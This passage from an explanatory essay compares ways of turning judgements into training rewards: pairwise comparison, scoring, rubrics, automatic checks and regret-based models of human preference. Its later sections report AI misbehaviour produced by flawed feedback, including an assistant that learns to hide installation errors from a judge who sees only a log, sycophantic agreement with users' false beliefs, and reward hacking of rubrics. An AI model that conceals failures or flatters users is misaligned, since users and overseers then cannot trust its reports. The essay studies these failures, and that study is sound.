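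If cycles within one judge are this rare, they provide little reason to replace the hidden reward with a game between policies. This argument does not apply to cycles that arise from combining several judges or raters.

### Comparing everything with one reference

Many benchmarks save money by comparing every model with one fixed reference model. For 22 models, this takes 21 comparisons per prompt instead of the 231 needed to compare every pair. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tried each of 22 models as the reference and compared the resulting rankings with one based on human votes. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the correlation ranged from 0.32 to 0.58, depending on the reference.

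The strongest model, o3, was the worst reference. It beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and those wins gave no information about how the others ranked among themselves. Very weak models cause the same problem when they lose to all the others. The best references were in the middle of the ranking, where they beat some models and lost to others.

The same problem could affect training. If a policy receives a reward only for beating a fixed answer, the reward stops distinguishing between its responses once they all win. A developer would then have to replace the fixed answer or measure how clearly each response wins.

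### Scoring against written criteria

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good response. It makes scoring more specific, because the judge can check whether a medical answer mentions a dangerous drug interaction instead of deciding what a 7 out of 10 means. Feng and colleagues found that rubrics can also make comparisons more consistent. When a judge wrote one set of criteria for each question and used it for every pair of responses, cases where its verdict changed with the order of the responses fell by 16%.

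Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train a 7-billion-parameter model. For each prompt, a stronger model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria. In one version, a judge marks each criterion as met (c = 1) or not (c = 0), and the reward is

r = Σ w·c / Σ w,

where the weight w is 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall, 0.7 for important criteria and 0.3 for optional ones. Suppose a rubric has one essential, one pitfall, two important and one optional criterion. A response that misses one important criterion and the optional one earns 2.6/3.6, or 0.72. In the other version, the judge reads the rubric and gives one overall score from 1 to 10.

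The version with an overall score did best. Compared with training on plain scores, it improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, which may favour a model trained on them, so the smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is better evidence of general improvement.

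Another experiment shows how much the reference answers mattered. Training on plain scores led to 23.9% on HealthBench, and scoring against a reference answer led to 31.7%. Rubrics led to 35.9% when they were written with access to the reference answer, but only 32.0% when they were written without it. None of these methods used comparisons, so the study doesn't show that rubrics are better than comparing.

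Rubrics also reintroduce invented numbers, since nothing in the data makes an important criterion worth 0.7 of an essential one. The choice of criteria can also create a bias. In the two sets of rubrics in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 76% and 90% of the criteria required something to be present, and few required something to be absent. A policy could exploit this by adding more material.

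Even a precise rubric doesn't guarantee accurate scores. In *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), four models graded 224 handwritten exam answers from high-school students against a step-by-step marking scheme. Their marks differed from the expert's by at least two points on 26% (Qwen 3.5 Plus) to 49% (DeepSeek-V3.2) of the answers. A second human grader marked 50 of the answers and never differed from the expert by that much. All four models were more accurate on solutions written by language models, so the problem may be smaller in training, where the responses come from a model.

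### Automatic checks

For some tasks, a program can replace the judge. It gives a reward of 1 if a mathematical answer matches the known solution or if code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. This is a score, but it requires no opinion about quality and has no order effects. The reward reflects only what the program checks, so a correct answer with a faulty derivation can still receive a 1.

Automatic checks can also be used to train the judge. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 22,000 pairs of responses in which one was meant to be better. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse response had a wrong final answer. For 17,000 ordinary requests, a model produced the worse response by answering an altered version of the request. A program could therefore check each verdict, and the judge was rewarded for picking the better response in both orders of presentation.

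This training raised the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 48.6% to 60.0% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs that the judge has to get right in both orders. On another benchmark, accuracy rose from 65.7% to 72.9% where a program could verify which response was correct, but only from 65.9% to 66.3% on people's preferences. Training with automatic checks therefore seems to improve a judge's ability to recognise correct answers much more than its ability to recognise what people like.

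### Choosing a protocol

An automatic check is usually best when it covers most of what matters. For open-ended tasks, the choice between comparing and scoring depends mainly on how similar the responses are and whether a policy will train on the verdicts.

Comparisons work well for ranking finished models, especially with a strong judge. The models often differ clearly, the judge can see each pair in both orders, and errors on close pairs do little harm. If comparing every pair is too expensive, a developer can compare each model with a single reference model, preferably one of middling quality rather than the strongest available.

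Scoring against a rubric is probably a safer default than comparing responses for reinforcement learning on open-ended tasks. It takes less computation for large groups of responses, and a confident tone seems less likely to sway the judge. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probabilities, helps separate similar responses, though not every provider makes those probabilities available. Scoring also suits small judges. None of these studies trained one policy on a judge's scores and another on the same judge's comparisons, so this recommendation is based on tests of the judges themselves.

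Developers can also train a judge on comparisons and then use it to score. Whitehouse and colleagues trained one version of their judge this way, rewarding it for scoring the better response higher. In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026), adding contrasting pairs of examples to the training data of small scoring judges raised their F1 score, a measure of accuracy out of 100, by 2.5 points. The judges still assessed each new item on its own.

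## Whether a stated preference is what a person wants

A judge who makes the same choice every time can still mislead an agent about what they want. The judge may be comparing a different quality from the one the training method assumes. They may see only part of what the agent did, or prefer a response because it agrees with them. They may also have no settled preference until someone asks.

### Rewards or decisions

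Christiano and colleagues' method assumes that people compare two clips by the total reward in each, which researchers call the partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge how far the agent fell short of the best possible behaviour. They call this shortfall regret. In a task without chance,

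regret = V(start) − [rewards in the clip + V(end)],

where V is the most reward the agent could still collect from a given situation.

Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step it takes towards a goal four steps away, so V(start) is −4. The table shows three clips of two steps each. In the third, the robot picks up a coin worth 1 point at each step, and coins disappear once collected.

| Clip | Reward in the clip | Best possible reward afterwards | Regret |
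|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Away from the goal | −2 | −6 | 4 |
| Away from the goal, collecting coins | 0 | −6 | 2 |

The first two clips have the same reward, so the usual model predicts an even split. If people compare regret instead, the same logistic curve predicts that they will prefer the first clip 98% of the time. With the coins, the third clip has 2 points more reward than the first but also 2 points more regret, so the usual model predicts that people will prefer it 88% of the time, while the regret model predicts 12%.

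When outcomes depend on chance, regret measures the quality of the decision, regardless of luck. Buying a lottery ticket is usually a poor decision, so a judge who compares regret counts the purchase against the agent even if the ticket wins.

Comparing decisions can also reveal magnitudes that comparing outcomes does not. Suppose a safe action yields 0, and a risky one has an even chance of winning w or losing 10. A judge who compares only outcomes and makes no mistakes ranks the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss, whether w is 9 or 11, although the risk is worth taking only when w is 11. A judge who compares decisions prefers the risky action when w is 11, even in a clip where it loses, and the safe action when w is 9. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons of regret always identify the best policies, even when the judge makes no errors. However,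 the judge has to know which decisions are best, which is much of what the agent is supposed to learn.

To see which model describes people better, the researchers taught workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to steer a delivery van around a grid. The van earned $50 for reaching its destination, lost $50 for hitting a sheep and lost a small amount for each move. Participants then compared pairs of three-step clips. After removing people who misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

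A model that gives every answer a 50% chance has an average loss of 0.69 on such data. The partial return model had a loss of 0.62 and the regret model had a loss of 0.57. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 54% and 57% for the answers people gave, so regret fits better but leaves most of the variation unexplained. The regret model also produced a nearly optimal policy more often when learning from small sets of preferences, though both models always did with large sets.

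### Mistaking regret for reward

Most systems still assume that people's answers reflect sums of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, worked out what happens if the answers reflect regret instead. The system then learns the negative of each step's regret. In the grid without coins, a step towards the goal gets 0 and a step away gets −2. A robot that maximises these numbers still goes to the goal, and it learns faster than with the true reward because each number already shows whether the step was right.

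Comparisons between clips of equal length don't determine the overall level of the learned rewards, because adding the same amount to every step doesn't change any comparison. An error in that level can change what an agent does. Suppose a step towards the goal should earn 0 and a step away should earn −2, but the learned rewards are 1.5 too high, at 1.5 and −0.5. A robot that steps back and forth then earns 1 point every two steps, and it can do this forever without reaching the goal. If the rewards are too low, an agent may end a task that it should continue.

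The researchers compared agents that used the learned numbers as rewards with agents that simply took the step with the highest number. Performance differed in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs. Mistaking the numbers for rewards is therefore often harmless, which may explain why the usual method works well despite describing people poorly. In 73 of the 75 runs, the bias towards ending or continuing the task correctly predicted which agent would do better. A partial remedy is to include clips that run past the end of the task, with a reward of 0 for every extra step.

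The two models of human preference make the same predictions when a language model writes one response to one prompt, because nothing follows the response. Their predictions can differ in long conversations or when a person judges unfinished work. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge a partial line of reasoning by imagining where it will lead.

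### What the judge expects of the agent

Under the regret model, a judge imagines perfect behaviour after the clip ends, but people may instead imagine what this particular agent would do. For example, a short road along a cliff is the best route for a perfect driver but too dangerous for a clumsy one. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such expectations affect comparisons. One group watched a video of a simulated car driving well, another watched it crash, and a third saw no video. All three groups then compared clips of faster driving with clips of more cautious driving, all of it legal.

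People who had seen the crash preferred caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015, with 46 people in each group). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the one that saw no video. The researchers also counted only answers given with extreme confidence. The result is modest evidence that two people with the same values can give different answers because they expect different things of the agent.

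The wording of the question also affects the answers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, asked one group "Which path do you prefer?" and another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" The second question moved answers significantly towards partial return, although each group had only nine people. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect, perhaps because people already tended to judge paths that way. A developer who wants people to compare paths by a particular quality can therefore train them to do so or ask about it directly, instead of guessing what they compared.

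### Judging only what is visible

People often see only part of an agent's work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) describes an assistant that installs software while a judge reads a log. The assistant can run a command that hides error messages. If the log contains nothing about the installation, the judge can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried.

Some made-up numbers show how this goes wrong. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. To the user, success is worth 6, a visible failure −4, a hidden failure −6 and no attempt 0. When the log is empty, the judge estimates a 10% chance of a hidden failure and so values the result at −0.6.

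| What the assistant does | Average value as the judge sees it | True average value |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows any errors | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Installs and hides any errors | 2.7 | 0 |
| Doesn't try | −0.6 | 0 |

An agent trained on this judge's comparisons learns to hide errors. It would stop hiding them only if the judge thought that more than two thirds of empty logs meant a hidden failure.

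Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The policy looks better than the best policy because it makes the judge overestimate its results more. When the judge underestimates results, the problem is overjustification, in which an agent gives up real value to correct the judge's impression. For example, a judge who distrusts a log that shows no detail may teach the assistant to print pages of detail that the user doesn't want.

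They proved that at least one of these problems must occur whenever training leads to a policy that looks best and the policy that is actually best looks worse. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model, so more data would not help. The result also applies to DPO.

A developer who knew exactly what the judge believed could correct for some of these errors. In four simulated cases, a method that accounted for the judge's limited view found the best policy three times, while ordinary RLHF never did. The researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the comparisons in that case did not contain enough information. For instance, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was prepared to hide errors. Comparisons can then show only the average value of the two possibilities, weighted by how likely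 the judge thinks each one is.

### A taste for agreement

Even a judge who sees everything may prefer a pleasant answer to a correct one. Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with users when it should correct them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how a slight bias among raters can grow during training.

Suppose the original model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and raters choose the agreeing answer over the correction 73% of the time. The reward model then scores the agreeing answer 1 point higher. Training multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(1/β), where β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model. With β = 1, the model agrees about 40% of the time, and with β = 0.5, about 65%. If the original model almost never agreed, the same bias would have little effect.

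To measure the bias, the researchers used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Generating more candidates and keeping the highest-scoring one made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. Optimisation therefore strengthens whichever kind of response the reward model favours, which on most prompts was correction.

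Agreement is often appropriate, so a preference for agreeable answers is not necessarily a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three sets of human comparisons in which the user had made a claim. A language model graded how strongly each response agreed with the user, from a firm challenge to explicit approval.

| Data set | Preferred response agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred response agreed less |
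|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The overall preference for agreement is weak in the first two data sets and almost absent in the third. Part of it is also justified, because it includes agreement with correct factual claims. When users made such claims, the response that agreed more was preferred more often than the one that agreed less, by 14 to 15 percentage points in the first two sets and by 4 in the third.

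For false moral or interpersonal claims, which are a more telling test, the difference was 23.4 points in favour of agreement in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's votes come from ordinary users, while Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to study differences in values. The prompts and responses also differed, so the study can't isolate the effect of the raters or their instructions. But all three data sets consist of comparisons, so the format alone can't explain why raters favoured misplaced agreement in only some of them.

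### Format or judgement

The best-known case of sycophancy involved scores. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had weakened the influence of the main reward signal.

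A thumbs-up is a two-level score rather than a comparison, because the user rates one response without seeing another. Using comparisons instead might not have helped, since a user who enjoys flattery may also prefer the more flattering of two answers. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers had found the model slightly "off", but that OpenAI released it because it did well in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users. Users liked the model in the short run by more than one measure. The main problems seem to be that people judged how an answer felt at the time and that OpenAI gave that judgement too much weight.

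*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) disagrees and attributes the problem to the question "which response is better?" A rater has to compress many considerations into one choice, and agreement with the user is easy to see, so it still affects that choice. The paper concludes that no amount of preference data can solve the problem. But a single score also compresses these considerations, and the near-zero result for Community Alignment suggests that comparisons don't have to reward agreement.

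The format may still matter. Seeing two answers side by side can draw attention to tone, as the experiments with machine judges suggested, but it can also expose a false claim if the other answer corrects it. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers could have the same people both score and compare the same flattering and corrective answers.

### When there is no ranking to report

The problems so far arise when people have preferences but report them badly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), questions whether preferences are the right target. They argue that a preference leaves out much of what people value. A record that someone chose one answer over another doesn't show whether the chosen answer was kinder, more honest or more useful, and these values may have no common measure.

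Suppose a writer asks a language model for feedback on a first novel. Response A is frank, response B is encouraging, and the writer can't say which is better. A⁺ is a copy of A with a small mistake corrected. If A and B were equally good, A⁺ would be better than B. If the writer still can't choose between A⁺ and B, then A and B may be incomparable rather than equal. This test isn't conclusive, because the writer may not notice such a small improvement next to the larger differences between A and B.

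People may also form a preference only when someone asks for it. Dandekar and colleagues mention research on this by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic. In their best-known experiments, many people chose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over a bet with a small chance of a large one, but then put a higher price on the second bet. Choices and prices can rank the same two options in opposite orders. This complicates Whitfill and Slocum's proposal to ask raters what an improvement is worth, but it doesn't show that choices reflect what people want better than prices do.

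Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe human feedback as a kind of survey measurement, in which the questions and the interface shape the answers. They cite studies in which people changed their answers when they believed the answers would train an AI system. Some overrode their own judgement to teach the system the norms they wanted it to have. Such answers may be better evidence of how people think a system should behave than of what they like.

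Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI systems with norms that suit their social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and having the people affected negotiate those norms. A patient may prefer to hear that a harmless-looking symptom needs no treatment, but a good medical adviser should mention the risk anyway. On this view, a sycophantic assistant is doing its job badly even when the user is pleased.

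People still have to judge whether a response follows a norm. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite evidence that raters have wide discretion in interpreting principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and that they use it differently. A developer could still train on comparisons by asking raters which response a good adviser would give, instead of which one they like. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal therefore changes the standard raters should use to compare responses more than it rules out comparisons.

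### Recording "cannot say"

Defenders of comparisons can reply that a rater can decline to choose between two options, and that a partial order, unlike a set of scores, can leave them unranked.

Comparisons let people answer "can't tell", but most training methods lose this advantage. Knox and colleagues dropped these answers, as Christiano and colleagues had done. The reward model still ranks the responses in those pairs by generalising from other pairs.

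Recording the answers as ties creates a different error. Suppose the data compare A⁺ with A, A⁺ with B, and A with B equally often, and that A⁺ always beats A while B ties with both. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry rewards put A⁺ about 0.76 above B and A about 0.76 below it. The model therefore predicts that the writer will prefer A⁺ to B 68% of the time, although the writer has no preference between them. Keeping the pairs unranked would avoid this, but the agent would then need another rule for choosing between frankness and encouragement, such as asking the writer or following a norm about how to give feedback.

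A "can't tell" answer is also ambiguous. It may mean that two values conflict, that the clip was confusing, or that the rater wasn't paying attention. A developer who wants to preserve incomparability would have to ask raters why they couldn't tell, since better information would help with a confusing clip but not with a conflict of values.

### What a change of format can fix

In the common case where two complete runs start from the same point and chance plays no part, the run with more reward also has less regret, because V(start) is the same for both and no reward remains to be collected after either. A comparison of the two therefore gives the same result whether people judge by reward or by regret. This isn't true of scores for runs from different starting points, because a judge may give a high score to a run that did well from a difficult start. Comparisons lose this advantage when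 people compare short clips, as they usually do in robotics, or when luck affects the result.

Asking judges for scores instead of comparisons does not give them the information they are missing. A judge scoring the empty log would also value it at −0.6, and those scores would teach the assistant to hide errors as effectively as comparisons would. Complete logs, independent tests and more time to check the work address the missing information. Misplaced agreement likewise calls for different raters, instructions or measures of long-term satisfaction, whether the raters give scores or comparisons.

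Comparisons have the clearest advantage over a single score when a person can't rank two outcomes, but only if the training method preserves the fact that the person couldn't rank them. An ordinary reward model does not preserve it.
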